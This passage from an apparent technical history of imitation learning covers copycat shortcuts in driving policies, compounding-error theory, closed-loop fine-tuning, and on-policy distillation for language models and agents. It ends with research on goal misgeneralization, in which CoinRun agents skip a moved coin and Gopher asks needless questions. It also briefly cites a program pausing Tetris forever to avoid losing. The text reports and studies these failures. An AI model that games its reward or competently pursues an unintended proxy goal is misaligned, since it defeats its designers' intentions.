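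| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

On Hopper, a version without the information penalty had an error more than ten times as large as behaviour cloning's when predicting the expert's next action, but it earned more than twice the reward. An open-loop test would therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order.

The adversary did not significantly improve results with camera images. Chuang, Yang and colleagues had more success in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), where they trained part of the network to predict the change in the expert's action. The fact that the driver was braking a moment ago is not enough to predict whether the driver is about to stop braking, so this part has to detect events that call for a change. The rest of the network combines this part's features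 with the current image. The method outperformed earlier remedies in CARLA.

Some newer policies have the opposite fault, with too weak a link between successive actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, studied diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise. In these policies the link was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the experts' behaviour, while older kinds of policy still repeated themselves more than the experts did. Torne and colleagues trained diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, almost the reverse of Wen and colleagues' method, and this on average tripled the success rate of policies with long histories. Even so, according to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often makes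 them worse.

### Causal confusion or compounding error?

Spencer and colleagues disputed the causal explanation in 2021. In statistics, a misleading confounder is normally a hidden common cause, but they argued that the recordings in de Haan and colleagues' experiments contained all the relevant variables. With unlimited data from every kind of situation, and a network able to represent the expert's rule, behaviour cloning would learn that rule. In practice, the network makes some errors, and feedback multiplies them. If it brakes by mistake, "brake" becomes its next input, so it brakes again. Spencer and colleagues considered this a particularly visible case of the compounding error that Ross and Bagnell had analysed.

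They divided imitation problems into three regimes:

- **Easy.** One of the available policies matches the expert exactly. With enough data, behaviour cloning can find it.
- **Goldilocks.** No available policy matches exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every situation that the learner will reach.
- **Hard.** No available policy matches, and the learner reaches situations that the expert never visits. Only an expert who can answer new questions, as in DAgger, can prevent errors from growing with the square of the task's length.

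In the Goldilocks regime, suppose the learner reaches any situation at most C times as often as the expert does. The cost of behaviour cloning then satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

where T, u and ε are the length of the task, the largest cost of one mistake and the error rate on the expert's situations. If a driver is half a metre off centre 1 percent of the time and the policy 20 percent of the time, C is at least 20. With C = 20 and u = 5, the bound grows in proportion to T once the task is longer than 100 steps.

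Spencer and colleagues proposed removing the factor C with a method named ALICE. It runs the policy in a simulator, then gives more weight to the expert's examples from the situations the policy reaches. The driver's few views from half a metre off centre would count 20 times as much. ALICE needs no new answers from the expert, but it cannot make up for situations that are missing from the expert's examples.

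Spencer and colleagues repeated behaviour cloning on standard simulated tasks. The policy usually came close to the expert, even when it also received the last action. On HalfCheetah, the average rewards were 4,388 without the last action and 4,338 with it, compared with 4,514 for the expert. On Walker2d, adding the last action reduced the average from 5,349 to 4,451, though the results varied widely. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy, and that earlier failures on them had come from weaker training or unsuitable networks. However, they did not test robots with missing speed information, the setting where Wen and colleagues had found copying.

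The evidence supports part of each account. Some of de Haan and colleagues' policies recovered when they had more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. The inertia problem grew with more data, but 100 hours in one simulated town is far from unlimited data about every situation. Both sides agree the cue is reliable in the recordings but not once the policy acts. They differ mainly on whether to find the true causes or correct for the situations the policy reaches.

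Spencer and colleagues accepted that de Haan and colleagues would be right if the expert acted on something the policy could not observe. For example, a driver might brake after hearing a siren that a policy with only a camera cannot detect. In the recordings, the driver's earlier braking is evidence of a siren, but when the policy is driving, its own earlier braking is not, because it cannot hear one. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) found that methods that train on the learner's own behaviour can cope with such hidden information if they can use history. Methods that use only the expert's recordings risk "latching" on to their own past actions.

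Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, described a shortcut that more data would not remove, even though nothing is hidden from the network. They trained a small network to correct a large robot policy, using moments when a human operator had taken over. The small network had to predict the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network receives the large policy's action as an input, it can subtract that action, but it then has to learn the operator's whole action from a few takeovers. As a result, it replaces the large policy instead of correcting it. Leaving out that input solved the problem. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10 to 53 percent. Guo and colleagues still regard causal confusion as a continuing risk, because each known form has needed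 its own fix.

### Shortcut learning as a general account

In their account of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues sorted the rules a network might learn by the tests each passes. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails when the data changes systematically. The intended rule works in all three cases.

Copying the last action fits this description because it succeeds on new recordings of the expert but fails on the road. Geirhos and colleagues described such failures as generalisation in an unintended direction. For example, a car that waits at a green light is still following a rule it learned, in a situation where the rule no longer works. They also argued that larger data sets rarely remove the opportunity for shortcuts, which is consistent with the growth of the inertia problem.

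The driving cases also show some limits of the account. In the examples of cows on beaches and X-rays from new hospitals, the new data came from outside the model. A copying policy can fail on the same road and in the same weather as in training, because its own actions break the link between the last action and the right one. Geirhos and colleagues' discussion of agents covers faulty reward functions, such as one that led a program to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing, and differences between simulators and reality, but not this kind of feedback.

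The last action can be a useful input, but a network makes a mistake when it repeats that action in a situation that requires a different one. A good driver does not switch pedals at every flicker in the image, and Spencer and colleagues noted that smooth control often depends on past actions. Wen and colleagues designed their adversary to preserve the useful part of that information.

The definition is also broad enough to cover ALVINN's failure when snow reversed the contrast between the road and its surroundings, although that failure did not require a spurious cue.

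Geirhos and colleagues advised researchers not to credit a network with an advanced ability if a shortcut could explain its results, and to test simple models that lack the information the task is supposed to require. This advice has proved useful for driving. On the driving data set nuScenes, a simple network that used the car's own motion could outperform elaborate systems in open-loop tests. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that when the elaborate systems received the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, these inputs largely determined the planned path and the systems used their cameras less.

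*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) introduced a closed-loop test for this shortcut. The test pairs one second of real driving from Waymo's recordings with several possible destinations, which require the car to turn left, turn right, change lanes or go straight. The car's past motion is the same in every version, so a planner that merely extends it cannot reach every destination.

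## 2021–2026: Training on the learner's own states, from cars to language models

The theoretical case for DAgger was that behaviour cloning's errors can grow with the square of a task's length. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that the growth is often only linear, and that under their assumptions no method that consults the expert during training does better in general. In 2025, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. In practice, engineers found that driving models improved when trained on their own simulated drives, and developers of language models adopted a similar method.

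### When behaviour cloning is enough

The older bound, T²ε, uses ε, the share of steps on which the policy disagrees with the expert. Foster and colleagues considered whole trips instead. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and let p be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a trip. The policy and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever one is driving, and distribution shift cannot increase it. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the cost of a T-step trip with a disagreement is at most T, so the expected extra cost is at most Tp.

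A simplified case shows how p falls as the number of recordings grows. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own rule, and 1,000 recorded trips. A candidate that makes a mistake on more than 1.4 percent of trips has less than one chance in a million of agreeing with the expert on all 1,000 recordings. The chance that any such candidate does so is therefore less than one in a thousand. This calculation does not depend on trip length, because a longer trip gives a policy more chances to make a mistake but also gives the recording more chances to catch it.

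The general result, for n recorded trips and |Π| candidate policies, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total penalty for a trip. If every step can add a penalty of up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. If the only penalty is 1 for failing to arrive, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the trip's length.

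This is consistent with the quadratic bound. If a policy makes one mistake in a fraction p of its trips, its error rate per step, ε, is p/T, so T²ε also equals Tp. The quadratic bound is stated in terms of the error rate per step, and the new one in terms of the number of recordings.

The new result depends on several conditions:

- **Loss.** Training minimises the log loss, which is the sum of ln(1/q) over all recorded steps, where q is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.
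- **Expert.** One of the available policies matches the expert exactly, and the expert does not act at random. With a random expert, the number of recordings needed may again grow with T², although it grows only linearly if no single action can change the later outcome by much.
- **Shared weights.** The policy uses the same weights at every step. With a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| itself grows with T, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can still help.

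Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The experts were neural networks, and the imitators had the same architecture, so they could in principle match the experts exactly. Making the tasks longer did not make the imitators noticeably worse. In a third test, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences did reduce performance, which Foster and colleagues attributed to the greater complexity of the rule the imitator had to learn.

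Foster and colleagues also found cases in which consulting the expert helps for other reasons. For example, an expert's first action may follow a very complicated rule, while correcting a wrong first action is simple. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction. They called their example somewhat contrived, but the drone that Ross and colleagues flew through a forest faced a similar problem, since judging exactly when to begin a turn is harder than turning away from a tree.

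Human drivers do not meet the second condition. Two people pass a parked van differently, and both may react to sounds that a camera does not record. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), error amplification reappears when no available policy can represent the expert.

### Why a steering angle is harder to copy

A network almost never reproduces a steering angle exactly. If it is wrong by a hundredth of a degree on every image, it disagrees with the expert at every step, so p is 1 and the bound is useless. How well the car drives then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

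Simchowitz and colleagues studied tasks that look easy in this respect. The expert's actions change smoothly with the situation, and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, whether the expert is in control or nobody is. The learner has only the expert's recordings and does not know how the machine responds to commands. Even so, there are tasks in which the imitator's error on some machine is at least proportional to

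1.05^T × ε

up to a fixed ceiling. Here ε is the size of the error that a good learning method can achieve in the expert's own situations. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to "simple" imitators, whose actions change smoothly, depend only on the current situation, and include no randomness except noise that is the same everywhere.

The proof uses two machines that behave identically in the recordings. The expert never deviates in one particular direction, so the recordings do not show how either machine responds to such a deviation. The imitator's response to it depends on a single number, a. With one choice of constants, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + a in the first machine and by −0.95 + a in the second.

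If a is −1.2, the deviation vanishes at once in the first machine, but in the second it more than doubles at every step and changes sides each time. If a is 0.95, the deviation vanishes in the second machine and more than doubles at every step in the first, without changing sides. The best compromise, −0.125, makes the deviation grow by 7.5 percent per step in both machines, or 37-fold after 50 steps. With no control at all, the deviation would die out in either machine, but the imitator would be ignoring what the expert does in the situations the recordings cover.

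In a simulation of such a task, closed-loop error rose during training while error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions eventually did better than every trained policy because the system settled by itself.

If disturbances do not die out without control, the factor can be 2^T after T steps, or about 1,000 after ten. In the worst tasks of this kind, no method that uses only the expert's recordings can avoid this growth, however complicated its policy.

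Even under these proofs, an imitator can limit its errors by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by training on recordings that cover more situations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially when disturbances die out by themselves. When disturbances do not die out, adding noise to some of the expert's demonstrations is enough, without consulting the expert again after each round of training. On a simulated humanoid, fixed-size noise worked more reliably than DAgger, whose partly trained policies performed poorly while collecting data, or DART, which adjusted the noise too aggressively.

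### Which theory fits steering

Some driving decisions, such as whether to turn left or right at a junction, resemble the discrete choices that Foster and colleagues analysed. Staying in a lane is closer to the setting that Simchowitz and colleagues studied. The steering angle is continuous, and a car that points slightly towards the verge does not return to its lane unless the driver steers it back.

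But an exponential lower bound describes the worst task in a class, and keeping a car in its lane may not be that task. If a constant steering error goes uncorrected, for example, the car's sideways displacement grows roughly with the square of the distance travelled, not exponentially. The simulated walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the task.

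The most useful result for steering may be Simchowitz and colleagues' proof that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert reliably recovers from disturbances. A careful driver's unaltered recordings lack that spread. Pomerleau's shifted images gave ALVINN an artificial version of it, although they would not satisfy the theorem's exact conditions.

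Many recent robot and driving models turn continuous movements into a fixed list of choices, called tokens, so that they can use the same kind of network as a language model. Rounding a movement to the nearest token introduces an error of its own, so steering does not become fully discrete. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of this rounding grows only polynomially with task length if the system is stable and the policy's probabilities change smoothly.

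These results all concern a policy that performs the same task in the same world as the recorded expert, so they don't cover changes in conditions such as snow, or a bridge where a barrier has replaced the grass.

### Guiding a model back to the human's path

Car makers have far too much data for people to label every situation their models reach. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, used the recorded path of a human driver as the teacher instead. Their method, CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K), starts with a model that behaviour cloning has already trained. The model predicts the movements of road users by giving a probability to each of 2,048 short movements, each lasting half a second. At every step of a simulated drive, the program does two things:

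1. It finds which of the 2,048 movements would bring the road user closest to its next recorded position, and stores that movement as the right answer for the current situation.
2. It takes the 32 movements that the model rates most probable, and carries out whichever of them ends closest to the recorded position.

After the drive, the model trains on the stored answers, and the program repeats the process with the updated model. If the best of the 32 movements leaves a car 30 centimetres too far left, the next answer corrects for it.

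The second step keeps those corrections sensible. If the model drove freely, the simulated car might go straight on at a junction where the real driver had turned left. Correcting it back to the recorded path would then mean cutting across the junction. When Zhang and colleagues trained on drives sampled freely from the model's five most probable movements, the model's realism score fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

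CAT-K also helped a model that plans a single car's path from a map and the positions of nearby vehicles. It lowered the model's collision rate from 5.7 to 4.2 percent, while further behaviour cloning raised the rate to 6.0 percent. The test used about 880 scenarios, so the improvement is roughly 13 fewer collisions.

*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a model that drives from camera images and had already learned from 20,000 hours of human driving in 25 countries. The model produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds, and a separate controller makes the car follow it. The simulator, AlpaSim, builds three-dimensional scenes from recordings of real drives, so it can draw what the cameras would see if the car left the recorded path.

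At each step, RoaD draws 64 possible paths from the model and follows the one closest to the human's. If that path is still more than three metres away on average, RoaD gradually blends it into the human's path. RoaD then treats the whole simulated drive as a new demonstration. It trains the model to repeat its own best attempts, whereas CAT-K calculates a separate correction for each position.

The training data came from 8,251 reconstructed scenes, with three drives in each. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested the model on 920 other scenes, chosen to be difficult. An incident in the table is a collision or a departure from the road:

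| Further training | Kilometres between incidents | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 5.3% |
| More behaviour cloning on real recordings | 0.42 | 6.3% |
| Human drives redrawn in the simulator | 0.50 | 4.6% |
| RoaD without guidance from the human's path | 0.48 | 5.8% |
| RoaD | 0.63 | 2.4% |

The comparisons help explain the gain. More recordings of good driving did not help the model, which had already seen 20,000 hours. Familiarity with the simulator's images accounts for only a small part of the improvement, because the redrawn human drives provided the same familiarity. Letting the model practise on its own drives was also not enough without the human's path to select the better ones.

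A second round of RoaD increased the distance between incidents to 0.66 kilometres but raised the collision rate to 4.2 percent. Incidents per drive rose slightly because collisions increased more than road departures fell. The distance between incidents still grew because the car travelled further per drive, an average of 158 metres instead of 147.

Artificial images can also introduce spurious cues, as the smear in ALVINN's shifted images did. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues therefore kept the model's image-processing layers fixed during the new training, so that it would adapt less to the simulator's visual flaws. They then tested it on 75 scenes drawn by a different rendering method. In those scenes, the distance between incidents rose from 0.33 to 0.58 kilometres, compared with a rise from 0.28 to 0.75 in the original kind of simulator. Some of the gain evidently depended on the simulator,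 but much of it carried over. They did not test whether it would also carry over to real roads.

### Teachers trained by trial and error

A human's recorded path is a poor guide once the car is far from it. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a second driving policy that can label any situation, as DAgger requires. This teacher is trained by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator that represents the road as lines and the vehicles as boxes. The simulator doesn't render images, so it needs little enough computation for the teacher to practise on a very large scale, including recovering from collisions and departures from the road.

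The student, which uses camera images, then drives in AlpaSim. At each position the student reaches, the program copies the scene into the simple simulator and lets the teacher drive on from there. The teacher's path becomes the student's training target.

Da Col and colleagues tested two public driving models on 441 new scenes. The overall score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 percent for TransFuser and from 3.9 to 37.1 percent for VaVAM. A version of RoaD reached 32.9 and 30.7 percent, respectively. However, TransFuser's at-fault collisions more than doubled, from 10.2 to 23.4 percent of scenes, so its higher score may not be an improvement for passengers. The distance it covered per infraction still rose from 0.23 to 0.43 kilometres, so other infractions must have become much rarer.

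In the same experiment, the version of TransFuser with the smallest open-loop error had the lowest closed-loop score. This version, trained with further behaviour cloning, planned positions that were on average 0.60 metres from the human's, but it scored only 12.8 percent in closed loop. The version trained with OPTED had an open-loop error of 1.67 metres and the highest closed-loop score.

A teacher with a complete map can also take actions that the student cannot learn to copy. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, the student's images show no reason to brake. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a method for the CARLA simulator, restricts the expert's field of view to match the student's. It also checks whether the expert could still recover from the situation before using the expert's answer. The check assumes that other road users will not react to the car in the next few moments,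 so it can be wrong when one of them changes course.

### From simulators to cars in use

These methods have improved models mainly in simulators. In the RoaD tests in AlpaSim, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and did not respond to the car, so a driver who would have braked in reality might drive into it. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues therefore ignored rear-end collisions. They also excluded events more than four metres from the recorded path, where the images become unreliable, which removed some of the situations in which errors had compounded most.

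*Lao Siji* (2026) examined openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people already use in ordinary cars. Its network plans the car's path and speed. When the released version drove in reconstructed scenes, its planned speed gradually fell towards a stop. This resembles the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues found, in which a stopped car stayed stopped, but the cause may not be the same. The reconstructed images also differ from real camera images, so the simulator may cause some of the slowing.

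The remedy is close to the original DAgger, except that each round of training starts again from the released weights and uses only the situations before a drive's first infraction. If the car is lagging and has nothing to yield to, the training target brings it back to the speed of the human driver or of the surrounding traffic. Where no suitable target path exists, training instead penalises errors such as planning to pass within 30 centimetres of a road edge or another vehicle. ChauffeurNet's training used similar penalties in 2018.

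The openpilot result shows that a released driving model can have a closed-loop fault that its designers would want to correct, but not how often the fault affects anyone on the road. A crash or recall would be evidence of distribution shift only if investigators had established both that the conditions were unfamiliar to the system and that the unfamiliarity caused the failure.

### A language model continues its own text

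A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In imitation learning terms, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers often fine-tune a model on text written by people or stronger models. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it in that text, which is behaviour cloning with the log loss.

In use, the model has to continue from its own text. Suppose it makes an arithmetic mistake in the second line of a solution. If all its training examples were correct, none showed how to continue after such a line, and the model may build the rest of the answer on the mistake. Kääriäinen analysed this problem in 2006.

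*On-policy distillation* corrects this by training on the model's own text. "Distillation" means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. "On-policy" means that the student produces the situations. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) set out the method, which works as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and, at every position, calculates how probable it finds each possible next token, given what the student has written up to there.
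3. Training adjusts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the student determines which states receive supervision and the teacher determines the content of that supervision. DAgger divides the work in the same way.

### The objective and one step of training

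Let x be a prompt, y the student's response, and sₜ the prompt together with the first t − 1 tokens of the response. Let π be the student and π_T the teacher. In the form given in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), training minimises the average, over all the positions in the student's own responses, of

KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σ π(v | sₜ) × ln [π(v | sₜ) / π_T(v | sₜ)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

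Suppose the student has written "7 × 6 =" and only three tokens are possible. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| 48 | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.92 |

The last column acts as a reward for each token. If the student writes "48", the reward is −2.30 and training makes that token less likely, whereas writing "42" earns +1.10 and makes that token more likely. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the average reward, weighted by the student's own probabilities, is the negative of the divergence. Here the average is −1.14, so the divergence is 1.14. A program can therefore use just the token the student wrote, or calculate the whole sum for more precision. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes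 Fails* describes a compromise that uses only the student's 16 most probable tokens.

If the student did write "48", it must predict what follows "7 × 6 = 48". The teacher then gives its own probabilities for what should come after this mistake, and these might favour a phrase such as "let me check". Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions would never include this position.

However, the student's text can also be unfamiliar to the teacher. The teacher would rarely write "7 × 6 = 48" itself, so its probabilities after that point may be less reliable. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* therefore argues that researchers must check a teacher's reliability on the student's text. The pilot who labelled a drone's flight without controlling it faced a similar difficulty.

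### Why it helps when the theory predicts no gain

Language models meet several of the conditions under which Foster and colleagues found no general advantage in consulting an expert. Tokens are discrete, training uses the log loss, and the model uses the same weights at every position. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) nevertheless attributes part of the benefit of on-policy distillation to reducing compounding error.

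*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that the student often cannot represent the teacher. A small model may be unable to learn all the ways a large one solves a problem, and minimizing the reverse divergence allows it to concentrate on one of them. Suppose the teacher uses two equally good methods half the time each, while the student uses the first 99 percent of the time. The reverse divergence is about 0.64. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which is about 1.61 because the student gives only 1 percent probability to a method the teacher uses half the time. The student therefore has to use some of its limited capacity on both methods.

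A third possible benefit arises when the teacher makes mistakes. If a recorded solution goes wrong halfway through, everything after the error may be useless as an example. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proved that a learner can avoid this problem by asking the expert for advice at individual positions in its own text. This result concerns noise in the expert's answers, whereas the original analysis of DAgger concerned task length.

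Finished text is enough for ordinary fine-tuning, but on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for particular tokens, and the teacher and student normally have to share a vocabulary. A commercial model that returns only text therefore cannot be the teacher in this form of distillation. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several teachers, in which a program sends each prompt to one of them according to the prompt's subject.

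### Agents that act over many turns

A language-model agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, over many turns. Its mistakes change the environment as well as the text. If it deletes the wrong file on turn 3, the file is still missing on turn 20.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adapts DAgger to this setting in two ways. In the first, the student and the teacher share control, and the teacher's share falls towards zero over the rounds of training. In the second, the student acts alone for a randomly chosen number of turns before the teacher takes over. Early in training the student might control only the first two turns of a twenty-turn task, and later the first fifteen. The teacher then demonstrates how to continue from the state the student reached, much as the human driver did in HG-DAgger.

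The student learns from the teacher's actions with the ordinary log loss, so training does not require access to the teacher's probabilities. But the teacher must be able to act competently partway through a task that another model began, and the student needs an environment where its mistakes do no real damage.

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) uses only recorded expert runs, without a live teacher. At each point in a recording, it generates the current student's next action, then trains the student to prefer the expert's action to its own likely mistake. For instance, if the expert read an error message and the student would have run the same command again, training raises the probability of reading the message relative to rerunning the command.

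Unlike plain imitation, this training targets mistakes that the student would actually make. The student learns not to repeat the failed command, but because every situation still comes from the expert's run, it does not see what to do after repeating it.

The choice of teacher also limits how well any of these methods can correct shortcuts. If the teacher is a stronger model that relies on the same spurious cue as the student, it will assign high probability to the student's mistakes, and more rounds of training will reinforce them. Even a competent teacher's corrections may not give an agent the goals its designers intended.

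## 2021–2025: Agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong goal

When a concrete barrier replaced the grass beside the road, ALVINN swerved and the safety driver noticed at once. A system can also fail while acting skilfully. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin in a video game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

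These agents learned by reinforcement learning, so nobody had to demonstrate the task. Training made actions more likely if they led to a higher reward, a score for how well the agent did.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

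Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, so moving right and getting the coin always earned the same reward during training. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place, and the agents generally carried on to the end of the level without collecting it.

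An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how often this happens. Their agent, trained the same way, got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that only moved or jumped right. They thought the agent's small advantage might come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also repeated the experiment, and their agent's score hardly changed when they made the coin invisible.

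When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed the coin much less often when it was moved. Randomizing its position in a larger share of levels reduced the misses further.

This is compatible with Pomerleau's argument that a few bridges would not have stopped ALVINN from steering by grass. Ignoring the grass would have made ALVINN's steering less accurate on ordinary highway. In CoinRun, an agent that heads for the coin loses no reward on ordinary levels, because the coin is at the end anyway. If an agent that runs to the end hits a moved coin by accident 56 percent of the time, and 2 percent of levels have moved coins, it misses only 0.9 percent of the available reward, but it gains nothing on the other levels to make up for that loss.

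### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the intended objective, R. In goal misgeneralization, an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little of that reward, apparently because it is optimising a different one, R′. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. Either an "agent" was pursuing some reward, or a "device" was following a fixed rule that links observations to actions without any goal:

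p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible rewards R and the second over possible rules d. The weights η measure how plausible each reward or rule was before anyone saw the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device.

Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on paths they constructed in a small grid world. For paths that led straight to the goal's former location, they calculated a probability of over 99.9 percent that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route, the probability was about 7 percent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and sensible weights are hard to choose. For CoinRun, the researchers had to judge the goal from the agents' behaviour.

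Shah and colleagues gave a broader definition that covers any learning system. It has three conditions, all of which concern the new situation:

- The system does not do what its designers intended.
- Its behaviour amounts to performing some other task well.
- It is capable of the intended task, which means that a little further tuning would make it perform that task well, compared with learning from scratch.

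The system need not represent a goal internally or want anything. "Goal" here describes behaviour.

One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert program through a three-dimensional world. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and received repeated penalties. It scored far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received.

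### A yellow gem and a needless question

In CoinRun, the agents could rely on a direction instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The line appeared in a random place each time, so the agent couldn't rely on location. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match either the shape or the colour of its old target. It went to the yellow gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way.

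The agent pursued the wrong goal only if its designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. The training reward was correct for either goal, but it did not specify which one they wanted.

The same thing can happen without a game or any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example conversations about arithmetic. In each, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then calculated the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

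### Whether ALVINN had a wrong goal

ALVINN's reliance on grass fits part of this description. Throughout training, the grass reliably indicated the correct steering direction, just as the end of the level reliably indicated where the coin was. ALVINN was a simple network that had no memory and made no plans, but this does not rule out a wrong goal, since the CoinRun agents also chose each action from a single image.

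The third condition, capability, is hard to apply to ALVINN. The lane lines were still visible on the bridge, and a network of the same kind could learn to steer by them. But ALVINN needed only about four minutes to learn a road from scratch, so the test of "a little further tuning" barely distinguishes what it could already do from what it still had to learn.

The stronger objection concerns the second condition. ALVINN swerved when it reached the bridge, and the swerve can't be explained as skilled performance of some other task. In CoinRun, the end of the level was still there after the coin had moved, whereas a network that followed grass had nothing to follow on the bridge.

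Langosco and colleagues also argue that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal only if its training was varied enough for its skills to work in new places. Their agents trained on 100,000 levels, whereas the network that failed on the bridge trained on about two miles of one highway.

A better test would move the misleading cue without removing it. Pomerleau came close to this when he turned his vehicle around on the dirt road, which put the ditch on its left instead of its right. A network that competently followed the ditch would have kept a steady distance from it, even if this took the vehicle off the road. Instead, the vehicle stayed on the road but weaved from edge to edge, so it was still doing the intended task, but badly. This was shortcut learning with a partial loss of skill, which meets neither definition of goal misgeneralization.

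The grass network might have behaved differently on a highway where the grass gradually curved away from the lane. If the vehicle had smoothly left its lane and stayed at the usual distance from the grass, it would have kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal. Pomerleau did not test this, but it is possible, since another of his networks kept the vehicle parallel to a railway line.

### More varied training

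The obvious remedy is to train agents in situations where the intended goal and the proxy goal that merely accompanies it require different actions. In the CoinRun experiments by Shah and colleagues, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in the level.

Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at varying positions within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

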